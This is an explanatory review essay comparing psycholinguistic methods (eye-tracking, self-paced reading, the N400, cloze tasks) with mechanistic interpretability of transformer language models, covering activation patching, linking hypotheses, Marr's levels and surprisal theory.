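# Psycholinguistics and mechanistic interpretability: how far the study of language processing in people carries over to language models

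## How researchers study language processing in people and in models

Psycholinguistics is the study of how people understand, produce and learn language. Much of it concerns sentence processing, or what happens word by word, within fractions of a second, as someone reads or hears a sentence. Nobody can observe this process directly, so psycholinguists infer it from reading times, errors, electrical signals at the scalp and the effects of brain damage. Mechanistic interpretability is a younger field whose researchers study artificial neural networks, especially language models, which are networks trained to predict the next piece of a text. These researchers record the numbers inside a model as it runs, and alter some of them to see how the output changes.

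Psycholinguistics and mechanistic interpretability were in contact before the name "mechanistic interpretability" appeared in 2020. In 1991 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman tracked the internal states of a small network as it processed a sentence word by word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) includes this work in its history of mechanistic interpretability. Researchers who test the grammar of language models have also borrowed the minimal pair from psycholinguistics. For example, they give a model "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself" and check which sentence gets the higher probability. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on what language models know of syntax, many of which use such tests.

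A test like that shows that a model and a person prefer the same sentence, but not whether they arrive at the preference in a similar way. Any answer to that question depends on what the measurements of people and models can show.

### A sentence in a reader

When people read, their eyes rest on one spot (a fixation), then jump to another (a saccade). Fixations last 200 to 250 milliseconds on average and saccades 20 to 80, according to Bolliger, Haller and colleagues (2025) in *EMTeC*, a collection of eye-movement recordings from 107 people. A forward saccade covers seven to nine letters, and readers take in nothing while their eyes are jumping. *Eye movements when viewing advertisements* reports that readers skip about 30 per cent of words and that 10 to 15 per cent of eye movements go backwards. On these averages, a person reading "He spread the warm bread with butter" would fixate about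 five of the seven words, probably skipping a short and predictable one such as "the", and would finish in under a second and a half.

Electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages through electrodes on the scalp, picks up a slower response. Marta Kutas and Steven Hillyard found it by accident while looking for a different brain signal, according to the review *Time is of the Essence*. They showed people sentences one word at a time. Three quarters ended normally, and the others ended strangely ("He planted string beans in his car") or absurdly ("I take my coffee with cream and dog"). The strange and absurd endings produced a negative wave that peaked about 400 milliseconds after the word appeared and was largest for the absurd ones. Researchers call this wave the N400. Most words evoke one to some degree, and unexpected words evoke a larger one. The bread sentence comes from the same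 line of work. In *Category Mistakes Electrified*, it ends with either "butter" or "socks", and "socks" evokes the larger N400.

Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* that the eyes typically reach the next word after about 200 milliseconds, so a reader who has just looked at "bread" is usually on "with" by the time the N400 to "bread" peaks. The time spent looking at "bread" may therefore reflect little of the processing behind that peak. Kuribayashi and colleagues compared 21 language models with four kinds of human data, which differ in how directly they reflect the processes they are supposed to reveal.

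*OneStop*, an eye-tracking dataset from 360 readers, defines gaze duration as the time from when the eyes first enter a word to when they first leave it. The great merit of this measure is that it comes from fairly natural reading. But *Feedback beyond accuracy* describes reading speed and eye movements as "indirect measurements of cognitive activity", and theorists still disagree about how words affect eye movements. Bolliger and colleagues compare two models. In E-Z Reader, a word's frequency and predictability affect how long the eyes stay on it and whether they land on it at all. In SWIFT, a random timer triggers the eyes' jumps, and a difficult word can only delay the timer. If SWIFT is right, some of the variation in gaze durations comes from the timer rather than the words. Readers also pick up letters from beyond the word they are looking at, so in the phrase "warm bread", the time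 spent on "warm" may include some early processing of "bread".

Self-paced reading needs only a computer and a keyboard. Dashes hide the sentence, and each key press uncovers one word and hides the previous one again. In *Lexical and Grammatical Aspect in On-line Processing of English Past Tense*, a reader who had pressed twice saw the word "loved", with a dash in place of each letter of the other words. The computer records the time between presses. Readers can press the key before they have fully understood a word, however, and difficulty with one word often shows up on a later one, which psycholinguists call spillover. In *Semantic and Syntactic Interference in Sentence Comprehension*, the experimenters expected a verb to slow readers down when similar words earlier in the sentence competed with the one the verb needed. Of the two effects they tested, the syntactic one was not detectable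 at the verb (t = −0.02, where about 2 counts as reliable) and appeared only in the words that followed (t = 2.03).

Self-paced reading also changes how people read, because they cannot skip a word or go back to one. *Predictability effects during reading comprehension are not modulated by a visuospatial working memory load* reports that giving readers a second task reduced the advantage of predictable words in self-paced reading but not in eye-tracking. The researchers suspected that the key-pressing procedure caused the difference, since it may demand more of people than ordinary reading does.

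In the Maze task, the reader sees two words at each step and has to choose the one that continues the sentence. After "He spread the warm bread with", for example, the choice might be between "butter" and "arrived". Both are real words but only one fits, so the reader has to relate them to the sentence so far before choosing, which keeps comprehension from lagging behind. For that reason, *Predictability of the Retrieval Site Does Not Modulate Interference* treats the response time as a highly localised measure, meaning that it shows difficulty at the word that causes it. However, the task is artificial because people do not normally read by rejecting alternatives, and the response time includes a decision that ordinary reading does not require.

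EEG needs no key press and provides a signal for every millisecond, but it is hard to say what the signal represents. The size of the N400 varies with how common a word is, how predictable it is, how closely it relates to the words before it and how many other words resemble it in spelling. It is not a general response to anything unexpected, since a word in an oddly large font does not typically evoke a larger N400, and a grammatical error more often evokes a later, positive wave. *Speed-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Brain and Behavior* notes that researchers' definitions of the N400's function vary "tremendously". Researchers who agree on every voltage in an experiment can still disagree about whether the wave reflects finding a word in memory or fitting its meaning into the sentence.

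### The same sentence in a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. A transformer first splits the text into tokens. A short, common word is usually one token, while a rarer word may be split into several. The model replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers, and adds information about the token's position in the text. Each token's running state starts as this vector and changes as it passes through a stack of layers. The models that Kuribayashi and colleagues tested had between 6 and 64 layers.

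A layer does not overwrite the state. It adds to it, in two instalments:

state after layer 5 = state after layer 4 + output of attention + output of the feed-forward part

The same holds at every layer, so the state near the top of the stack is the original vector plus everything the layers below have added (leaving aside a rescaling step). Interpretability researchers call this running total the residual stream. Its additive form is important to them because it lets them ask what one part of one layer contributed and what would happen without it.

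Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. For every token, a head computes a query, a key and a value, which are vectors shorter than the token's state. When the model is processing "with", the head multiplies the query of "with" by the key of each token up to that point, divides by the square root of the vectors' length, and turns the results into weights that sum to 1. It then mixes the tokens' values in those proportions and adds the result to the state of "with". If "spread" has a weight of 0.6 and "bread" has a weight of 0.3, most of the mixture comes from those two words.

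The feed-forward part works on one token at a time, so information about "bread" can reach the state of "with" only through attention. It expands the state into a much longer vector, applies a simple function to each number (in the original transformer, one that sets negative numbers to zero) and compresses the result back to the state's original length. Barez and colleagues describe a rough division of labour in which attention moves and combines information across the text, while the feed-forward parts transform it and often retrieve facts.

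After the last layer, the model multiplies the final state of "with" by an output matrix. This gives a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. "Butter" gets a high probability and "socks" a low one. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

A standard transformer sends every token through the same number of layers, so it takes no longer to process an unexpected word than an expected one, and nothing in a forward pass corresponds to a reader's pause. Models that predict the next token, such as the GPT series, use only the words so far, as a reader does on a first pass. BERT, an older transformer from Google, uses the words on both sides at once. Graichen and colleagues found that 59 per cent of the studies in their review looked only at two-sided models like BERT, while 28 per cent looked only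 at next-token models. Much of what researchers know about syntax inside transformers therefore comes from models that do not process words in the order a person reads them.

### Watching, reading out and intervening

The simplest way to study a model's internals is to run many texts through the model and note what makes a given part respond. Barez and colleagues recount that people who inspected single neurons by hand in earlier networks found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of the line. In larger models, single neurons are harder to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (July 2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, describes a neuron that responds both to plural nouns and to comments in Python code. Researchers developed sparse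 autoencoders to separate such mixtures into cleaner components.

Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal states as input and predicts a particular piece of information, such as whether the subject of the sentence is singular or plural. Another tool for reading information from a state, the logit lens, applies the model's output matrix to the state at a middle layer to see which next word the model would favour at that depth. If a probe succeeds, the information is present in the state, but Graichen and colleagues stress that this does not show that the model uses it to make predictions.

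To find out what a model uses to produce its output, researchers change something inside it and observe the result. In a study that Graichen and colleagues describe, Ferrando and Costa-Jussà identified the parts of Google's small Gemma 2B model that handle agreement between subject and verb. When they pushed the internal states for Spanish inputs towards those for English inputs, the model switched its prediction between singular and plural verbs. Researchers changed anything inside a model in only 19 per cent of the studies in the review.

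The bluntest intervention is ablation, in which a researcher switches off part of a model by setting its output to zero or, less arbitrarily, to its average over many texts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the method's weakness with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". If ablating one feed-forward part ruins the answer, the researcher learns that the part mattered but not what it contributed. The model's states in this run carry the information that the text is in English, that it concerns the Colosseum and that it states where something is, and losing any of these could have ruined the answer.

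Activation patching narrows the question by replacing a state with another real state instead of a blank. It takes two prompts and, as *PatchLens* (2026) sets it out for non-specialists, three forward passes:

1. Run "The Louvre is in", which leads to "Paris", and save the internal states.
2. Run "The Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome", and note the scores of the two cities.
3. Run "The Colosseum is in" again, but at one chosen layer and token put in the state from the Louvre run. Let the rest of the pass proceed as usual and compare the scores again.

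If "Rome" led "Paris" by 5 points before the swap and leads by 1 point after it, the swap has an effect of 4. A large effect means that the chosen state carries information about which landmark the sentence names. The effect cannot come from information about English or location statements in general, because the two prompts share those features. The choice of partner prompt therefore determines what the experiment tests. Pairing the Colosseum sentence with an Italian version would show where the model represents the language. Pairing two Colosseum prompts, one to be completed with the city and the other with the country, would show what determines the kind of answer. Researchers then repeat the swap at every layer and token to map where the model represents the difference between the prompts.

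Such a map needs careful reading. Restoring a state tests whether it is sufficient for the behaviour, while spoiling it tests whether it is necessary, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that neither implies the other. If a correct answer requires both part A and part B, restoring A alone in a failing run changes nothing, because B is still wrong, and a researcher may conclude that A is irrelevant. Spoiling A in a successful run would have ruined the answer. If A and B are instead backups for each other, restoring either one repairs a failing run, but spoiling only one does nothing to a successful run. Heimersheim and Nanda add that a result covers only the kind of prompts used to obtain it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* also passes on the concern that a patch might activate a pathway that is inactive when the model runs undisturbed.

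Researchers disagree about which of these tools count as "mechanistic". In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) distinguish four uses of the word: work that establishes causal mechanisms inside a network, any work that describes a network's internals, any work from the research community that grew up around the label, and all interpretability research. Barez and colleagues use the causal sense, while Graichen and colleagues include any study of a model's internal dynamics. The same probing paper can therefore count as mechanistic in one survey but not in another.

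### Linking hypotheses

Reading times are measured in milliseconds and the N400 in microvolts, while a language model's predictions are probabilities. To compare them, a researcher has to state a linking hypothesis, which is a rule that relates the quantity in the model to the measurement in the person. The same data can support a theory under one linking hypothesis and contradict it under another.

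*Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* (Shain, Meister and colleagues, 2024) describes rival rules for how a word's predictability affects the effort of reading it. On one view, readers prepare for likely words in advance, which saves effort in proportion to the word's probability. On another, effort rises in proportion to surprisal, which increases by the same amount each time the probability falls by the same factor. Suppose three words have probabilities of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. Under the first rule, the difference in reading time between the first two words should be ten times the difference between the last two, and the smaller difference would be hard to detect in most experiments. Under the second rule, the two differences should be equal. A language model supplies the probabilities for both rules but does not determine which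 rule is right.

The rule also has to allow for everything else that affects the measurement. Word frequency alone can account for 30 to 90 milliseconds of the time spent on a word, according to *Feedback beyond accuracy*. Kuribayashi and colleagues therefore used a regression that predicts the time on each word from its surprisal, length and frequency, and from the same three values for each of the two words before it. They included the earlier words because of spillover, in which a word affects the time spent on the words after it. This assumes that a word's effect ends within two words, which is itself a small linking hypothesis.

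Other comparisons rest on stronger assumptions. A model's layers follow a fixed order, as do the stages of human processing, so Kuribayashi and colleagues compared early layers with fast measures such as gaze duration and late layers with slower ones such as the N400. However, layers have no duration in milliseconds, so the comparison initially rests only on the shared order. For brain recordings, researchers commonly train an encoding model, a regression that predicts the recorded signal from a language model's internal states. They take a good fit as a sign that the states and the signal carry similar information.

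Two other methods for studying people resemble interventions on models. In structural priming, people who have just encountered a sentence structure tend to expect it or use it again, and psycholinguists infer that the two sentences share a mental representation. A researcher with access to a model can directly copy its internal state from one sentence into another. Studying aphasia, the loss of language abilities through brain damage, resembles ablation because researchers in both cases infer what a part did from the effects of losing it. Saphra and Wiegreffe consider the ability to run such causal experiments the great advantage of studying networks over brains. A neurologist cannot choose what a stroke damages, whereas an interpretability researcher can choose which part of a model to remove and then restore it.

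| Human method | Nearest counterpart in a language model | What the pairing assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time on a word | Surprisal of the word | Less probable words take more effort, by a stated rule |
| Time course (gaze duration, then N400) | Layer depth | Later layers correspond to later moments in the reader |
| Structural priming | Swapped states (activation patching) | What carries over between sentences is a representation of structure |
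| Brain recordings | Probes and encoding models | Information that a simple classifier or regression finds is part of the processing |
| Brain damage (aphasia) | Ablation | The ability that disappears is the one that the missing part served |

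## What the comparison can and cannot claim

A researcher who compares a method for studying people with a method for studying language models may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that the two fields can borrow each other's methods. A stronger one is that people and language models solve the same problem when they process a sentence. The strongest is that they solve it by the same steps.

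Borrowing a method takes few assumptions. A minimal-pair test, for example, works on anything that responds differently to two sentences, whatever goes on inside it. But the experimental controls have to be borrowed too. Futrell and Mahowald (2025), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, illustrate this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. It gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical string is about 64 times more probable because its words are more common, a difference that a minimal pair would have controlled for.

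Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, extend the parallel from single methods to the history of the fields. In the 1960s many psychologists stopped explaining behaviour purely by stimulus and response and began to study mental representations. Davies and Khakzar see a similar shift in interpretability, from methods that explain a network's output by its most influential inputs to methods that examine its internal states. Angius, Perconti and colleagues (2025), in *Making sense of transformer success*, likewise conclude that researchers explain language models in the same ways as cognitive scientists explain people. But they add that cognitive scientists have long built artificial systems to understand natural ones, assuming that they would at least understand what they had built. With language models that assumption fails, and it is hard to tell whether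 explaining the model would help to explain the brain.

### One sentence at three levels

In a scheme that the vision scientist David Marr published in 1982, the claim that people and language models face the same problem belongs to a different level from the claim that they solve it in the same steps. The computational level covers what a system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps that turn one into the other. The implementational level covers the physical medium that carries out those steps.

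At the computational level, a reader and a model that have both reached "cabinet" in Futrell and Mahowald's example "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" have the same task, which is to find a suitable continuation for the words so far, here a plural verb. When researchers tested GPT-2 on sentences of this kind, it gave the correct verb the higher probability in every case after a plural subject and in 79 per cent of cases after a singular one. Human accuracy is 85 per cent. The scores are similar, but two systems with similar scores can make their mistakes on different sentences.

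At the algorithmic level, a system could choose the verb after "the keys to the cabinet" in several ways. It could copy the number of the nearest noun, "cabinet", which would give "is". It could register that the subject is plural and carry this forward from word to word. Or it could search the earlier words for the subject once it needs a verb. The last two methods both give "are", so the choice of verb cannot show which of them a system used.

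A model's choice of verb can at least rule out the possibility that it copies number from the nearest noun. Futrell and Mahowald describe an experiment by Ahuja and colleagues, who trained models on text in which every verb stood right next to its subject. In such text, a verb that agrees with its subject also agrees with the preceding noun. The models still preferred "The key to the cabinets is" to "The key to the cabinets are", although they had never seen a subject separated from its verb.

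At the implementational level, a reader's neurons exchange electrochemical signals, while a language model runs as arithmetic on a chip. In *Are Language Models Models?*, Resnik (2026) says that language models clearly cannot serve as models of people at this level. He finds using them this way poorly motivated at the algorithmic level and problematic at the computational level, and prefers to call them tools.

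To apply Marr's scheme to a trained network, researchers have to find out what information its vectors hold, which Davies and Khakzar call semantic interpretation, and what the network does with that information, which they call algorithmic interpretation. Davies and Khakzar regard it as trivial to call a transformer's vectors its representations and the forward pass its algorithm. The model performs the same multiplications and additions for every sentence, and knowing them does not settle whether it carries the subject's number forward or searches back for it.

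Researchers also disagree about which of Marr's levels similar internal states belong to. Davies and Khakzar follow Marr in placing representations on the algorithmic level. In *Lost in Translation*, Tosato, Notsawo and colleagues (2024) treat a resemblance between a model's states and brain activity as evidence mainly about the computational level, because an intermediate state is just the output of one stage and the input to the next, and two systems can pass through similar states using different operations. On this more cautious view, even an excellent match between a model's layers and a brain recording doesn't settle whether the two share the same steps.

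### From the same problem to the same steps

People and models may not be solving the same problem. A reader predicts upcoming words, as a model does, but also has to work out what the writer is talking about. In a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article, McDermott-Hinman and Feiman argue that the same difference appears in learning. Children have to learn how words refer to things, and concrete nouns are over-represented among their first words. Early in training, a model's output consists largely of "the", full stops and commas.

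In *Across the Levels of Analysis*, Nair and Phillips (2026) accept that unlikely words are harder to process but have doubts about the explanation. Surprisal theory ties a word's difficulty to its improbability, but as a computational-level account it leaves open how a reader arrives at anything like a probability. They compare it with the derivational theory of complexity of the 1960s, which tied a sentence's difficulty to the number of grammatical transformations in its analysis. Psycholinguists now cite that theory as a warning, although some of its findings about which constructions are harder have survived.

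Every effect of predictability in a language model comes from calculating probabilities, but in people some of the effect may come from elsewhere. "Butter" is a likely ending for "He spread the warm bread with", but people also associate it with bread whatever the sentence. Krieger and colleagues, in a 2025 study cited by Nair and Phillips, concluded that model probabilities do not separate predictability from association. They therefore doubted that the probabilities can explain what the N400 reflects.

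Even if people and language models solve the same problem, it takes a further argument to show that they solve it in the same steps. Futrell and Mahowald rely on the contravariance principle, which Cao and Yamins proposed in 2021. When a problem imposes many competing demands, few solutions satisfy all of them, so systems that solve it are likely to resemble each other. There are dozens of algorithms for sorting a list of numbers, which is an easy problem. Recognising objects is hard, and networks that engineers built to do it developed edge detectors in their early layers, much like those in the visual cortex. Futrell and Mahowald expect some convergence for language as well, because a language user has to store words, cope with new contexts and do both quickly.

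Resnik replies that language is hard in a different way from vision, because it consists of very distinct subproblems. The principle might then apply to each subproblem separately, or to none of them. Futrell and Mahowald answer this objection in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), their response to the commentaries. They argue that psycholinguists have overstated these divisions and that much evidence suggests people process sounds, grammar and meaning together.

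Resnik also points to sharks and dolphins, which both have to catch prey, though sharks detect electric fields and dolphins use echolocation. Futrell and Mahowald respond that dolphin scientists would still learn a great deal if they had some sharks that were easy to examine. They probably would, but part of what they learned would be how a different mechanism achieves the same end. This is a good reason to study language models, even if models and people turn out to share no steps in processing language.

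### The inference from fit

Much of the evidence for shared processing consists of a model's success in predicting human data. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. A quantity from a language model predicts a human measurement, as surprisal predicts reading times.
2. The best explanation is that the model and the reader process language in the same way.
3. So they probably do process language in the same way.

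Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, find a cruder version of the argument in published research. If a model correlates with human data, it does what humans do; this model correlates with human data; therefore it does what humans do. The argument is valid, but Guest and Martin doubt that anyone believes the first premise. They point to how researchers react to adversarial images, which are pictures altered in ways people cannot see but that make a network mislabel them, for example by calling a panda a gibbon. If correlation with human judgements implied human-like processing, a network that correlated well should not make such mistakes. Yet researchers who find these mistakes do not conclude that the correlation was never there, and usually adjust the network or its training instead.

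Guest and Martin think the premise should be that if a model does what people do, it will correlate with human data. Inferring the mechanism from the correlation then affirms the consequent, like concluding from a wet street that it has rained.

Scientists do of course reason from effects to causes, and a wet street is some evidence of rain. How much evidence it is depends on what else would have wet the street. In terms of probability,

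odds of shared processing after the fit = odds before × P(fit if processing is shared) ÷ P(fit if it is not)

Suppose a certain fit would occur with probability 0.9 if people and models shared their processing. If it would occur with probability 0.6 without shared processing, finding it raises the odds of shared processing by a factor of only 1.5. If it would occur with probability 0.1 without it, the factor is 9. The argument therefore depends on its second premise, and on how easily a model could fit human data for some other reason.

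One such reason is a confound. Long words tend to be rare and hard to predict, and they also take longer to read, so a device that only counted letters would predict reading times to some extent. Some correlations have even less basis, such as one between the activity of mouse neurons and cryptocurrency prices, from a paper that Guest and Martin mention. In another commentary on Futrell and Mahowald, Murphy and colleagues cite work that traces many matches between models and brain data to confounds such as the rate at which words arrive and their position in the text.

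Another reason is that researchers are free to choose the linking hypothesis. A researcher who compares each of a model's 24 layers with three human measures has 72 chances of finding a fit. Even if there were no real relationship, three or four of the comparisons would still be expected to pass the usual 5 per cent test of significance. Fine-tuning a model until it fits the slowdowns in garden-path sentences (sentences that mislead the reader at first) adds more freedom. When a prediction fails, the same freedom lets a researcher blame the linking hypothesis and keep the model.

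Finally, different algorithms can produce the same output. Guest and Martin give the example of two mantelpiece clocks with identical faces, one driven by clockwork and the other by a microchip. You cannot learn how the gears work by taking apart the clock with the microchip. A similar problem arises in comparisons with brain recordings. Tosato and colleagues note that next-token transformers, bidirectional transformers such as BERT and older recurrent networks all have internal states that correlate with brain activity, and that researchers do not agree on which correlates best. These networks process sentences differently, so the correlation alone cannot show that any of them processes sentences as the brain does.

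Reading times provide a similar case. Nair and Phillips report that a predictive coding model, in which each level of a network predicts the activity of the level below and passes on the errors, predicted natural reading data about as well as language models of similar size. Nair and Resnik both co-wrote the study, so it is not independent of the critics, but it is the right kind of evidence for their point because it shows that a rival mechanism can achieve a comparable fit.

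One way to strengthen the second premise is to use controlled sentences, which rule out many confounds. "Which customer did the waitress serve?" and "Which waitress did the customer serve?" contain the same words, so any difference in how people respond to "serve" has to come from who is doing what to whom. Results from such controls can also count against a model. Nair and Phillips cite work in which model probabilities did not adequately reproduce the human pattern for such role reversals.

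Researchers cannot tune a linking hypothesis to data that do not yet exist, so a correct new prediction is much stronger evidence than a fit to old data. Futrell and Mahowald cite a 2021 study by Lakretz and colleagues, in which strategies found inside neural networks led to correct new predictions about human performance. This evidence supports the comparison only for those strategies.

Controls and new predictions help less in determining whether two systems that behave alike also work alike, because systems with different mechanisms can give the same results on every test researchers run. To tell them apart, researchers have to intervene on their internal parts.

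### Unequal access

Researchers can easily run a model on the same sentence again, either exactly as before or with a single value changed. They can't repeat a person's reading so exactly, because the person remembers the sentence and reading times vary. Futrell and Mahowald add that vision research has drawn on detailed recordings from animals, but no animal can stand in for a person processing a sentence.

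Researchers have some causal evidence from people. Tosato and colleagues point to brain lesions and electrical stimulation, which have helped map the areas involved in language. They want researchers to compare such evidence with the effects of switching off or boosting parts of a model, because comparisons of outputs and internal states do not reach the algorithmic level. They think similar effects would suggest that people and the model use equivalent algorithms.

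Similar effects of damage in people and models would be evidence of similar mechanisms only if the effects matched in detail, for example if corresponding kinds of damage led both to make the same agreement errors on the same sentences. A broad similarity is not enough, since removing the spring from a clockwork clock and the battery from a digital one stops both, although they work differently. Even a detailed match would still need careful interpretation, because similar methods gave misleading results when researchers tried them on a microprocessor whose design they already knew.

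Access also depends on the model. Companies withhold the training data and internal states of many commercial models. Futrell and Mahowald recommend open models such as Pythia and OLMo, whose developers have published how they trained them and on what data. This openness partly answers the worry that a language model is as mysterious as the brain it is supposed to explain. Though the model may still be mysterious, researchers know its design and can find out exactly what text it learned from.

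The evidence for shared steps is therefore uneven. By interfering with a model, researchers may be able to establish that it carries the subject's number forward from word to word, but they mostly have to infer from errors, reading times and brain signals whether readers do the same.

### Will interpretability reveal the algorithm?

Futrell and Mahowald's article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* raises the question of how clear an answer interpretability can give on the model's side of the comparison. They explore it with a thought experiment about c-command, a relationship between positions in the tree that linguists draw for a sentence. In "The girl's mother hurt herself", the phrase "the girl's mother" c-commands "herself" but "the girl" does not, which is why "herself" refers to the mother.

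Suppose one neuron in a model had a positive activation whenever the first of two words c-commanded the second, and a negative activation otherwise. Futrell and Mahowald would conclude that c-command is useful for processing English and that a system can learn it without much built-in knowledge of language. They would also have a concrete proposal for how a network of neurons, perhaps including the brain, could represent it. Failing to find such a neuron would be harder to interpret. The researchers might have used the wrong method, people might need c-command while models do not, or neither might need it. Futrell and Mahowald stress that no real experiment would give such a clear result.

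They defend linguistic structure without relying on neat results. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they call it a "real pattern", a description that lets us predict a system's behaviour far more simply than its physical details would. A grammatical subject can be real in this sense even if no single part of a brain or model corresponds to it.

The philosopher Raphaël Millière largely agrees with them but thinks interpretability can deliver more. Many statistical regularities count as real patterns, but an algorithm is more specific because it is a sequence of steps. Millière proposes using causal abstraction to test for algorithms. A researcher writes down a candidate algorithm as a set of variables, such as whether the subject is singular or plural and which form the verb takes, and looks for parts of the model's internal states that correspond to them. If the correspondence is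 real, changing those parts should alter the model's output just as changing the variables would alter the algorithm's.

Activation patching could distinguish the two procedures that lead to the same verb in the keys example. An experimenter would run the model on "The keys to the cabinet in the hall" and "The key to the cabinet in the hall", then replace the states of "cabinet" in the plural run with those from the singular run, at every layer. If the model passes the subject's number along from word to word, the prediction should shift from "are" towards "is". If it retrieves the number directly from "keys" when it predicts the verb, the swap should make little difference.

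Millière himself raises the objection that, with a complicated enough correspondence, any network could be said to carry out any algorithm. He would therefore allow only fairly simple correspondences, and would require the candidate algorithm to predict what happens under new interventions and on sentences unlike those in training. He thinks either outcome would be informative. If models converge on an algorithm that psycholinguists had proposed for people, that supports the algorithm as a good solution to a hard problem. If the models do something else, psycholinguists may have reason to look again at the human case.

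In their response, Futrell and Mahowald share his enthusiasm for the method but are "perhaps more skeptical" about how clean the answers will be. Networks spread information over many units, and an overly expressive interpretability method can find structure that is not there. Futrell and Mahowald expect brains to be similarly untidy, since they also compute many things only approximately, so neither should be judged by whether it perfectly matches a textbook algorithm. If swapping the state of "cabinet" changed the verb as predicted in 80 per cent of sentences, the model might be carrying the noun's grammatical number forward and sometimes making errors, or it might be doing something else that usually gives the same result. To decide between these explanations, a researcher would have to find out what the other 20 per cent have in common.

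## Word predictability and reading time

The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability given the words before it. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit:

surprisal of a word = −log₂ P(word | words before it)

Suppose a model has processed "He spread the warm bread with" and gives "butter" a probability of 1 in 4, "jam" 1 in 32 and "socks" 1 in 65,536. The surprisals are 2, 5 and 16 bits, because each halving of the probability adds one bit. A word certain to come next would have a surprisal of zero, and there is no upper limit. When a word is split into several tokens, its surprisal is the sum of theirs. If the model splits "marmalade" into two tokens and gives the first a probability of 1 in 64 and the second, given the first, 1 in 2, the word's surprisal is 6 + 1 = 7 bits.

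### Surprisal theory

According to surprisal theory, the effort of processing a word is proportional to its surprisal. Hale (2001) proposed this in *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model* for a reader with a probabilistic grammar, which assigns a probability to every sentence structure it allows. Each new word rules out some of the remaining structures. Hale defined the effort at a word by the total probability of the structures it rules out, which is equivalent to defining it by the word's surprisal.

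Levy (2007), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, a paper published in the journal *Cognition* in 2008, arrived at the same quantity without assuming any particular grammar. He supposed that a reader keeps all the structures that fit the words so far in play, each with a probability, and that effort comes from revising those probabilities. To measure the size of a revision he used relative entropy, also known as Kullback–Leibler divergence:

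size of the update = sum over structures of [new probability × log₂(new probability ÷ old probability)]

In a toy example, a reader has reached "The girl saw the boy with" and considers only four possible endings for the sentence. The next word is "a".

| Possible ending | Probability before "a" | Probability after "a" |
|---|---|---|
| his dog | 1/2 | 0 |
| red hair | 1/4 | 0 |
| a telescope (the girl looked through it) | 1/8 | 1/2 |
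| a telescope (the boy was carrying it) | 1/8 | 1/2 |

Before the word appeared, its probability was 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4, so its surprisal is 2 bits. Both remaining structures become four times as probable, so the size of the update is ½ × log₂4 + ½ × log₂4, which is also 2 bits. The two numbers are always equal, because a word rules out some structures and leaves the others in the same proportions. If the word's probability is p, the probability of each remaining structure is multiplied by 1/p, and log₂(1/p) is the surprisal. In the toy case, the next word, "telescope", has a surprisal of zero and leaves the probabilities unchanged, although the reader still doesn't know who had the telescope.

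The proof requires that nothing outside the sentence changes the reader's expectations at the same moment. Linking a change in belief to effort requires a further assumption, that the brain represents probabilities as levels of activation, so that a larger change in belief is a larger physical change. In *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) trace this assumption to a footnote of Levy's.

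Levy's result answers the objection to the theory that readers would waste effort by constantly working out the probabilities of words they had not yet seen. On his account, they don't need to do this, because their expectations about the next word are implicit in their analysis of the sentence so far. Surprisal measures how much they have to update that analysis when they read the word.

Levy called surprisal a "causal bottleneck" because, in his theory, sentence structure affects difficulty only through the probabilities of words. Two systems that assign the same probabilities predict the same difficulty, even if one has a detailed grammar and the other has none. Researchers can therefore test the theory with a language model that nobody has taught any grammar, but a successful test cannot show how a reader arrives at the probabilities, which is the question Nair and Phillips raised. Yoshida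 and colleagues note that the theory may still include some assumptions about the algorithm, since Hale had in mind a reader who follows every possible analysis in parallel.

### Replacing human guesses

Testing the theory requires an estimate of how probable the reader finds each word. Researchers have traditionally used the cloze task, in which people see the beginning of a sentence and supply the next word. If 70 out of 100 people write "butter", its cloze probability is 0.7.

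Cloze estimates work well for likely words, but many of surprisal theory's predictions concern unlikely ones. In an example from Yoshida and colleagues, a step from a probability of 0.0001 to 0.0099 should affect reading time as much as one from 0.01 to 0.99. If a word's true probability is 1 in 10,000, there is a 99 per cent chance that none of 100 participants will produce it, which would make its cloze probability zero and its surprisal infinite. Shain and colleagues estimate that matching a language model's precision would take millions of responses for every context.

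A language model can estimate a probability for any word, however rare. Smith and Levy used a statistical language model in 2013 and found that reading time rose in proportion to surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability. Brothers and Kuperberg, who used cloze probabilities and specially written sentences, found in 2021 that reading time depended on the probability itself. Shain and colleagues tested both accounts on six collections of English reading data, containing over 2.2 million measurements. Reading times kept rising as a word's probability fell below about 2 per cent, whereas they should barely change in that range if effort depended on probability itself. A regression based on raw probability also predicted new data worse than every version based on surprisal. When Shain and colleagues reanalysed Brothers and Kuperberg's data with probabilities from GPT-2, surprisal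 fitted better there too.

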